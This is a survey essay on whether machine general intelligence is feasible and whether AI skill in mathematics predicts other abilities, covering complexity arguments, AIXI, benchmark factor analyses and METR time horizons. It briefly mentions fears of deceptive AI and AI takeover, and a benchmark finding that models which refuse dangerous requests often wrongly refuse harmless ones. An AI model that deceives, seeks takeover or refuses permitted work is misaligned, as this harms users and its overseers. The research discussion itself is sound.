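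In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the argument switches from one kind of data to another. Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, while the examples in Hirahara's problem may come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could learn human behaviour well and be useless on the others. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn from all such sources, which researchers have roughly known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

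The proof uses no facts about people, so it would work equally well for other kinds of data. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet learned to recognise in 2012. The same reasoning would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, and so is the trivial task of learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT problem hard because SAT is NP-hard in general. A computer can always solve a SAT problem quickly if each condition involves only two variables.

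Van Rooij and colleagues say they made Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. They did give her perfect data and a very low target. But they also required her method to work on any data a computer can sample quickly, and building a human-like machine doesn't require that. We don't know how much harder this requirement makes her task, so we can't conclude that the real one is at least as hard.

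Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow very complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message with pen and paper, which a machine might never learn from the messages and encrypted results alone. Guerzhoy answers that the data could include the intermediate steps people write down, or a program that carries out the procedure, and either could make the procedure much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, but we learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from that. A full repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

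Machines can also handle some complicated behaviour without predicting it exactly. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) studies learned models as efficient ways of producing probabilities, since a language model doesn't always give the same next word. A model given an encrypted message can assign every letter about the same probability, which is as well as any person without the key could do, even though the model hasn't broken the code.

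The theorem also fits badly with what language models do. Van Rooij and colleagues write that current systems fail to reach even Dr Ingenia's low target. A program that picked the next word at random from 50,000 words would be right once in 50,000 attempts on average, and language models predict the next word of human writing correctly far more often than that. Writing is only part of human behaviour, but language is one of the abilities the theorem is supposed to put out of reach. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes it hard to see what result would change their minds.

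*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known sceptical arguments by the limit they depend on. Many that seem to be about what a computer could ever do are really about what a language model could learn from a feasible amount of data. Usually, nobody knows enough about human thought to prove or refute such a claim. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible.

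### Designing a mind from nothing

Some people who worry about AI risk have also suspected that general intelligence is intractable. An earlier LessWrong post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, imagines giving every program a score for intelligence and searching for one with a high score. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. The post conjectures that every search method would need time that grows exponentially with the length of the program.

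The main reason for the conjecture is that general intelligence would be a kind of "magic wand" that could be used on every other problem, and complexity theory seems to rule out tools that powerful. The author admits that this argument is vague. Taken literally, it would also rule out general intelligence in people, who have it and still can't solve every problem.

A more basic objection from commenters was that complexity theory describes how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, while researchers want to reach one particular level of intelligence. Even if the time grows exponentially, reaching the human level might still be practical. Researchers also don't need the shortest or best program, only one that works. The author agreed that the human level could be feasible even if the conjecture were true, but defended the argument as a reason to take the possibility of intractability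 seriously.

One of these commenters also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out programs for chess or object recognition, which people had already built. The author replied that it applied only to general intelligence, because narrow programs are not magic wands. On this view, success at chess is no evidence about how hard it is to design a general intelligence. The reply is less convincing for today's language models, which do many different things with one network.

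### No free lunch

According to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, roughly, no learning method does better than any other when we average over all possible problems. This seems to cast doubt on the idea of general intelligence.

Suppose each of four days is either wet or dry, which allows 16 sequences. A forecaster sees the first three days and predicts the fourth. If she always expects the fourth day to be like the third, she is right for 8 of the 16 sequences, and she does equally well if she always expects the opposite. No method can do better, because any given first three days are followed by a wet day in one sequence and a dry day in another.

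This result depends on giving all 16 sequences equal weight. In a town where the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always predicts no change is right 70 per cent of the time, and one who always predicts a change is right only 30 per cent of the time. The problems people meet usually have regularities like this, but most of the problems in the theorem's average have almost none to learn. For example, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 wet or dry days have a description even 11 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

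People do no better than machines on this average, so if the theorems ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would rule it out in people too.

They do rule out successful learning without any assumptions. Researchers call the assumptions built into a learning method its *inductive biases*. AlexNet, for example, was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. It would help much less if someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way. As Guerzhoy grants, nobody may ever find inductive biases that suit general intelligence, but no theorem shows that none exist.

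The theorems also don't settle how many sets of biases a general intelligence would need. If chemistry, conversation and housework each required its own set, researchers would have to find them one at a time, much as Hanson expects. The transformer's success at translation, programming and mathematics suggests that one set can work for many tasks, at least those involving text.

### AIXI and the expectations of AI-risk thinkers

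In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that would be good at practically everything, although nobody could build it. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ. A 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what has happened so far, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to the rest. The prediction method alone, without the choice of actions, is called *Solomonoff induction*.

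No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. But even at a length of 100 bits, barely enough to store a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible programs.

In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, one reader said that the best general agent takes only a few hundred lines of code, and that narrower human abilities such as vision and humour are harder. Another replied that the limited AIXI is essentially brute-force search, which is best only for an agent that knows nothing about its problems in advance. In the real world, a program that started with some relevant knowledge would easily beat it. The first reader denied that it was brute force. Either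 way, the few hundred lines are useless without an impossible amount of computing power, so they don't show that general intelligence is easy.

A critic in a 2015 LessWrong discussion thought that ideas like AIXI had misled AI-risk thinkers. They seemed to the critic to expect a superintelligence to be a near-ideal reasoner that could figure out how the world and human psychology work from very little data and few experiments. The critic doubted that this was physically possible, and pointed out that recent advances in machine learning had all needed very large datasets.

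A defender who knew people at MIRI denied that anyone there had come to fear deceptive AI or engineered diseases "by staring at the equation for AIXI". The defender said that people at MIRI drew their expectations from other sources, such as differences in ability between people and the known limits of human brains. The defender considered AIXI useful because it was precise enough to discuss properly, and because problems that even AIXI couldn't solve showed where the theory of intelligence was weakest. The defender also asked for a statement by someone at MIRI that made sense only if the speaker was thinking of a near-perfect reasoner rather than a machine that surpassed us as we surpass chimpanzees.

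The critic cited a remark by Yudkowsky that a "Bayesian superintelligence" could think of Einstein's theory of gravity after watching a moment of ordinary video. The defender replied that Yudkowsky mostly used the phrase to mean any superintelligence, and had believed that AI could take over the world long before he knew of AIXI. The critic had also cited Anna Salamon. The defender conceded that she might give AIXI some weight, but noted that she had immediately called it a "theoretical toy".

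The history supports the defender on where Yudkowsky's fears came from. But an idea can influence someone's expectations without being their original source, and the remark about gravity does resemble AIXI. An agent with unlimited computing power would consider every short theory of physics from the start, while a real machine would have to find the right one. A theory that took 300 bits to write down would be one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of that length. A machine with good heuristics wouldn't need to try them all, but then the claim depends on how good its heuristics are, which we can't learn from AIXI.

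When the critic asked whether MIRI really expected machines to learn so much from so little, the defender said it should be possible "to some extent", especially in mathematics. MIRI had no agreed view on how much slow experiments would hold an AI back. Since then, machines have needed the least new data from the world to advance in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Today's models still learn from far more text than any person reads, so the critic has been right on this point so far.

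They also disagreed about how far intelligence was likely to exceed the human level. The critic thought that more extreme claims deserved less probability unless there was evidence for them. The defender replied that someone in 1850 would have had no good reason to think the fastest possible flying machine was only ten times as fast as the fastest bird. This is a useful warning against treating people as the natural standard, but the defender chose a technology that turned out to have a lot of room for improvement. The best gas-fired power stations already turn about 60 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, so their efficiency can never double. We can't tell from either example how much room for improvement intelligence has.

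### What human brains prove

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb. Since people are generally intelligent, general intelligence must be mathematically and physically possible in an object of that size. Brains have no known way to solve large NP-hard problems exactly, so general intelligence can't depend on solving them.

To conclude that a computer could be generally intelligent too, we have to assume that it could imitate whatever the brain does. Most AI researchers take this for granted. The physicist Roger Penrose doesn't, because he suspects the brain does something no ordinary computer can, as Guerzhoy notes in his survey of sceptical arguments.

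The existence of brains doesn't show that people can find a design for one. Using a solution can be much easier than finding it, just as someone can type in a second a password that a thief couldn't guess in centuries. Evolution did find a design, and *10 quick takes about AGI* treats this as an upper limit on how hard it is to devise the methods behind abstract reasoning. The limit is very generous. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms to work with, and it may also have been lucky.

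*Computation complexity of AGI design* defends the conjecture by appealing to luck. In a large enough universe, even an extremely unlikely design will appear somewhere, and observers will exist only where it does. The post supposes that one "hard" part of the brain arose by such an accident and that natural selection then improved an "easy" part around it. On this account, engineers could improve the easy part but would have to copy the hard part from the brain. The post presents the timing of human evolution as consistent with this account, but its author later called its treatment of the probabilities "unforgivably oversimplified".

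Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes brains are purely physical, and that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, has to accept an unpopular conclusion, either that P equals NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the usual view that P does not equal NP than to believe in such an accident. But a sceptic can avoid the choice by claiming only that evolution could have been a feasible process that was still far too long for any laboratory to repeat.

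Children are better evidence that learning can be feasible. A child learns to talk in a few years, so this kind of learning must be tractable for a learner with the right inductive biases. Evolution gave children those biases, and researchers would have to find them or manage without them.

The LessWrong author expected that people would have to reverse-engineer the brain to reproduce its hard part. Language models suggest that researchers can skip some of that work. Companies have trained them on text people have written, which is much easier to obtain than a working map of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Nobody yet knows how many of evolution's discoveries a machine can recover from text.

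## Whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others in current AI systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring an AI system's other abilities from its skill in one domain. The inference works fairly well for people. For example, a pupil who does well in mathematics is more likely than average to do well in physics and history. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but the evidence linking such scores to wider abilities comes from studies of people, and a machine might solve the puzzles without having those abilities.

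If skill in one domain also predicted skill in others for AI systems, the mathematical proofs of 2026 would be better evidence about AI's ability to do other kinds of work. Researchers look for this link by comparing many models' scores on many tests. They have found that scores on commonly used tests are strongly correlated, but several different causes could produce this correlation.

### How to extract a general factor

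In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, *g* for general intelligence, influenced all the scores. Researchers now look for a *general factor* in AI systems too, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They put the columns on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the *first principal component*. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and r isn't negative, the component covers this share of the total variation:

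share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

For twelve unrelated tests, r is 0 and the first component accounts for one twelfth of the variance, or 8 per cent. Its share rises to 54 per cent if r is 0.5 and 82 per cent if r is 0.8. A large first component therefore means that the tests rank models similarly, but it doesn't explain why they do.

*Factor analysis* is a related method that analyses only the variation the tests share. Its percentages are shares of that smaller total, so they aren't directly comparable with those for principal components. With either method, a small table will show some agreement by chance. To allow for this, researchers often generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the factors larger than those in the random tables.

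### How closely the tests agree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, that had scores on all twelve tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component was more than five times as large as chance would produce, and the second was smaller than chance would produce, so Zhu kept only one factor.

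Other researchers found much the same with different models and tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger set of models and ten standard tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models on 19 short tasks, from logical deduction to recommending films.

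| Study | Systems | Tests | Size of the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Kearns | Open models from one leaderboard | 19 | 72% of shared variation |

In people, according to Krakauer, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. So one AI model's scores on these tests are even more alike than one person's.

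Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a more varied set of tests, including video, computer use and the game Factorio. It finds a lower figure, with the first component explaining about half the variation in scores. Even this may be too high, because Epoch AI filled in scores for tests that many of the models hadn't taken. It used the nearest matches in the data, which assumes that similarity on some scores extends to others.

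Epoch AI relies on this agreement for its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale although few of them have taken the same tests. The index combines 41 benchmarks, using the scores of models that have taken more than one to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on an old test and 30 per cent on a new one, so the new test must be harder. If model B has taken only the new test and scores 60 per cent, the index places B above A and would predict more than 90 per cent for B on the old test. This works only if the two tests would rank models in roughly the same order. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its summary gives 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Its notes on method give these two figures the other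 way round, but in either case the category makes little difference.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected weak correlations, so these results count against their view, at least for the abilities the tests cover. The average in Zhu's data is also above the 0.7 threshold in *What General Intelligence Requires*, but none of Zhu's twelve tests is specifically about the two abilities that threshold applied to.

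A correlation also shows only whether models that do better in one domain tend to do better in another, not how well any of them do. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 5 and 8 in housework. The correlation is a perfect 1, but even the best model does housework badly. Models can therefore have a strong general factor and still all be strong in the same domains and weak in the same others.

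### Later models are better at almost everything

Models may do well on several tests at once simply because they are new. Suppose companies have to improve mathematics and coding separately, and do both every year. Last year's models average 20 in each subject and this year's average 80. Within each year, scores have a standard deviation of 10, and mathematics scores are unrelated to coding scores. If there are equally many models from each year, the correlation between the two subjects across all the models is 0.9. Yet among this year's models, a model's mathematics score does not help predict its coding score.

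Real data have this problem. One measure in Epoch AI's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove the effect of release date by analysing how far each model's score was above or below the usual score for its release date. In Krakauer's data, the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent of the variation, and all the correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. In Zhu's, the main factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the shared variation. Zhu's estimate of the change is very uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Still, both studies suggest that a model that is unusually good at one test for its release date tends to be good at the others too.

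The adjustment removes everything that changes over time, including the real improvement in newer models, so the adjusted figures are most useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. The unadjusted figures show whether progress in mathematics has accompanied progress elsewhere, and on these tests it clearly has. Neither set shows whether progress in mathematics caused the rest.

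Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as companies build more specialised models. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released in the year after March 2023, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. The second group contains only four models, though, and random scores for four models on four tests would often give a first component about that large. Zhu's much bigger sample from 2026 shows no sign of a break-up.

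Another of Krakauer's arguments has a mathematical problem. After removing the first component from the scores on five tests, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative, and took this as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. But the component weighted all five tests almost equally, so removing it was almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the correlations may still mean something, since the two tests of harder reasoning were positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and short programs.

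### The effect of size

Bigger models also tend to do better on most tests. When Kearns adjusted for how well a model of each size usually does on each of the 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can predict with a straight line. That share falls from 41 to 23 per cent, so among models of the same size, a good score on one task is only a modest guide to the score on another.

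Kearns regards the large factor in such studies as mostly a stand-in for model size, and therefore as a poor measure of ability. That objection is fair, but if making a model bigger improves its mathematics, translation and general knowledge without separate work on each, then the method is general in an important way. A correlation that comes from size is therefore stronger evidence for general progress than one that comes from companies improving their models one subject at a time.

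Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each system a general ability and a specific ability for each benchmark, and accounts for many of the systems being modified copies of the same few originals. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the scale for general ability and 0.52 in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge. For the other five specific abilities, which included mathematics, difficult science questions and following instructions, the change was between −0.08 and 0.13. So bigger models were better at mathematics mainly because they had higher general ability.

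A very high position on a leaderboard is less informative than this suggests. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the systems by general ability, the overall order was similar to the published one, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one system from the published top 1 per cent stayed there. A record score usually comes partly from ability and partly from luck or special preparation, and the very top systems tend to have had the most of both.

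The studies don't agree on how many abilities there are. Zhu found one using a rule for ignoring chance, but cites earlier work that found three in a set of 29 models and eight in a set of 60. Kearns's dominant factor split into two of nearly equal size when he stretched out the differences between scores near 0 and 100 per cent, even before he accounted for model size, whereas a similar change made Zhu's main factor larger. Any count of AI's general abilities therefore depends on the choice of method as well as on the scores.

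### One ability or many separate improvements

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which the scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately. Developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

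Psychologists have had the same argument about people. As Krakauer recounts, Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any single ability behind it if different tests draw on some of the same small skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, so their correlation will be about 0.5. In a set of twelve such tests, the first component covers 54 per cent of the variation. Language models have even more ways to acquire shared skills than people do, since companies train them on overlapping internet text and prepare them for the same well-known benchmarks.

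Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component, which was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this work apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics. The weakness doesn't seem to have lasted, given Claude's part in the reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has since put more work into mathematics or a more capable model improved at it without much special effort.

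In the deep world, a model that has just become much better at mathematics has probably become better at legal work too. In the contingent world, the improvement mainly shows that the developer worked on mathematics. It is also some evidence that the developer could do the same for law, but someone would first have to collect the data and find a way to check the answers.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual task that nobody has trained models to do, to see whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. A high correlation would be hard to explain in the contingent world. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests could make models look more specialised than they are.

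### Tests that resemble one another

The correlations may also be high because the tests have so much in common. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave reliable enough results. Most of these are about safety, but some are supposed to measure abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge test, but often they didn't.

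Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions. For each pair of tests, they predicted which questions a model would answer correctly, first from a single estimate of its ability and then from a separate estimate for each test. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Separate estimates raised this chance by 0.011 on average when the pair was a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning tests. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

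The method can detect a real difference. Some safety tests check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and estimating the two separately improved the predictions by 0.062.

In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, having the same format predicted agreement between tests' results about twice as strongly as having the same subject. For example, results on one multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those on other multiple-choice tests than to those on refusal tests with free answers. A test can also measure something different from what its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias with questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that we can't tell. A prejudiced model may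 choose John, but so may one that reasons badly, and BBQ scores followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests.

This weakens the case for treating a long list of benchmark records as independent evidence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise interprets its own large general factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The factor may also be general only across questions that people can write down and mark. Researchers have found a strong connection between skill in mathematics and skill on other questions of this kind, but they can't assume that it extends to physical tasks such as screwing on a bottle cap.

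### Time horizons in different domains

Correlations don't show how good a model is at anything, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, uses a measure that allows direct comparisons between domains. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing without help. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a professional an hour, though the model itself may take much less time or much more.

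METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length divides a model's odds of success by a fixed factor, about 1.8 on its own software tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. On a 15-minute task, two doublings shorter, its odds are about 3.2 to 1, or a 76 per cent chance. On a four-hour task, two doublings longer, its chance is about 24 per cent.

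METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks. These were the results for the best models of early 2025:

| Domain | Time horizon | How fast it was growing |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | At a similar rate |
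| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

The time horizons are out of date, but the gaps between domains are still informative. A model that could do programming work that takes a person an hour often could not do a two-minute task that required using a mouse and screen. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73 per cent of the tasks, typically in under two minutes each, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40 per cent. At the other extreme, models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

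Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap in computer use. The OSWorld paper found that they caused 75 per cent of the failures it examined, which suggests that models often chose the right action but clicked in the wrong place. METR doubts that this explains the similar results on WebArena, a benchmark in which models can read the contents of a web page as text.

A constant gap amounts to a delay. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than another, it must double between five and six times to reach the other's current length. At four months per doubling, that takes nearly two years, which is about how far behind METR found computer use to be. In this case, success in mathematics was poor evidence about the same model's ability at computer use, but it would have been reasonable evidence about the ability of models two years later, provided the rates stayed similar.

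Driving followed a different pattern. Its horizon took 20 months to double. The horizon for contest mathematics doubled every three months, and at that rate would have grown about a hundredfold in the same period. Progress in mathematics was therefore a poor predictor of even the speed of progress in driving. METR could not say which of these two cases is more typical, because computer use was the only domain in its sample with short horizons.

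The measure doesn't work at all for some tasks. Longer videos were barely harder for models than short ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67 per cent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The price of a freelance programming job was also not significantly linked to how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it. People pay more for jobs they expect to be harder, so this also suggests that difficulty for humans is an unreliable guide to difficulty for machines.

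The figures are also rough. Several of the benchmarks had no records of how long people took, so METR had to estimate. For one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR built an app and timed himself. Such errors could easily make one horizon twice as long as another, but they are unlikely to produce a fiftyfold gap.

METR revised its main set of tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) combined new measurements for recent models with the old ones for early models and again found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This supports the trend for one family of tasks but isn't evidence about other domains. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

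### Whether training on mathematics helps with anything else

Experiments can show more about cause than correlations can. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and it then improves in other domains, the improvement must have carried over from mathematics.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and compares other models that developers had already trained to reason. The tasks outside math included some that also need a lot of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and some that need less, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

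The result depended mostly on how the model was trained. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, which for mathematics usually means a correct answer. Models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning did much better on other tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models often got worse at a wide range of other tasks, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. One plausible reason is that training on a model's own attempts keeps it close to its existing way of writing, while training on someone else's solutions changes patterns it also uses for other tasks.

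The same mathematics score can be stronger or weaker evidence of wider ability, depending on how the model was trained. The score is better evidence if the model improved by trial and error than if it improved by copying solutions, which may even have made it worse at other subjects. OpenAI has not said how it trained its mathematical systems, which makes their results harder to interpret.

The experiment doesn't fully match either of Epoch AI's two worlds. Some improvement carried over to other tasks, which wouldn't happen in a purely contingent world. But the training method mattered more than it would in a purely deep world, where anything that made a model better at mathematics would make it better at everything. The other tasks were again text tasks, so the improvement on science questions doesn't show that training on mathematics would help a model control a robot arm.

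Hardy and colleagues found that training may improve one ability while harming another. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat did far better on the ability specific to an instruction-following test, but worse on the one specific to MuSR, a test of what its makers call soft reasoning. The gain was very consistent and the loss much less so. They only compared models that other people had built, so the chat models may have differed from the rest in other ways. They suggest that training a model to obey precisely might make its reasoning less flexible, but testing this would take an experiment.

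### From tests to paid work

Four of the twelve tests in Zhu's study are meant to stand in for paid work. One, GDPval, contains tasks from professional jobs, and the others involve working at the command line or using tools over many steps. Scores on these four tests correlated with scores on academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

Zhu then tried to predict each of the four from the other eleven tests. The average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between systems. Release date and scale accounted for 46 per cent without any test scores, so some of that is again the effect of newer models being better. The difference is good evidence that test scores help predict how well a model will do on work-like tasks, beyond how new it is. A more detailed set of three factors raised the figure to 81 per cent, but this advantage disappeared with some other prediction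 methods.

The eleven tests always included the other three work-like ones, and Zhu didn't try leaving out all four together. Doing so would better match the position of someone who knows only how a model does at mathematics and science. The predictions might not have been much worse, since the academic tests were so closely related to the work-like ones, but nobody can be sure without trying it.

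Predicting performance at real work from a work-like test is a bigger step. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Even benchmarks on something like customer service therefore consist of verifiable tasks. For this reason, METR expects almost any benchmark to be easier for AI than the real work in the same field, and it doesn't know whether the gap is constant or changes as models improve. A company that chooses models by their benchmark scores could see those scores rise for years without learning how large the gap is.

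Real work also depends on knowledge that a test leaves out. According to METR, a model with an eight-hour horizon can do roughly what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in eight hours. An experienced employee does much more in a day, because she knows which customer will complain, why the last attempt failed and whom to ask. A test has to provide all the necessary information at the start, so it can't measure what an employee learns over years at a company. This is close to Patel's point about knowledge specific to one company.

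The tests hardly cover some kinds of work. METR observes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that its nine benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. A nurse has to notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, and a manager has to find out why two good engineers have stopped speaking to each other. Models may be improving at these skills along with mathematics, but the tests behind the correlations don't measure them.

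## What forecasters inferred from narrow successes, and how they did

People forecast when a machine will be able to do a nurse's or a manager's job, even though no existing test can predict this. Enough AI forecasts have now come due that we can check whether AI-risk thinkers have judged worse than everyone else. We should count forecasts of a specific result, such as a machine winning a mathematics medal, separately from forecasts of general ability or economic effects, because the two kinds have gone wrong in different ways.

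### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's at 16 per cent. He gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

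If an AI won the gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 ÷ 8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should then favour him by 2 to 1. If not, the ratio would be 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano liked this way of keeping score in general, but thought it would also be reasonable to ignore the result, because neither had studied the question carefully.

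The gold came in July 2025. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's claim that an experimental language model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

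Christiano's 4 per cent forecast did better. In 2025 both companies' systems failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants managed. But that problem was algebra and the third was combinatorics, which Christiano expected to be harder for machines. Under the rule he had written, the forecast therefore depended on the third problem that year, and AlphaProof failed on it.

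Christiano had also written that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. If the machine couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would raise both by less. He was mostly testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and he added that the result would be weak evidence about "deep facts about intelligence", since he and Yudkowsky expected similar methods to work for proving theorems.

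A former olympiad medallist pointed out in the comments that a machine might win gold with a shortcut. Programs could already solve most geometry problems by brute algebra, and in a lucky year such as 2015, a collection of special-purpose solvers might score 35 points without being able to attempt the hardest problem. OpenAI said it had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". If that is true, the gold is better evidence of general ability than the bet required, but outsiders have only the company's statement to go on.

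Neither man treated the olympiad as a test of general intelligence. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* came closer, saying that once AI could beat people at mathematics, nothing fundamental would be left. Critics object to this inference. The bet paid off, but that confirms only that AI won the medal, not that the inference was sound.

### Other forecasts of specific results

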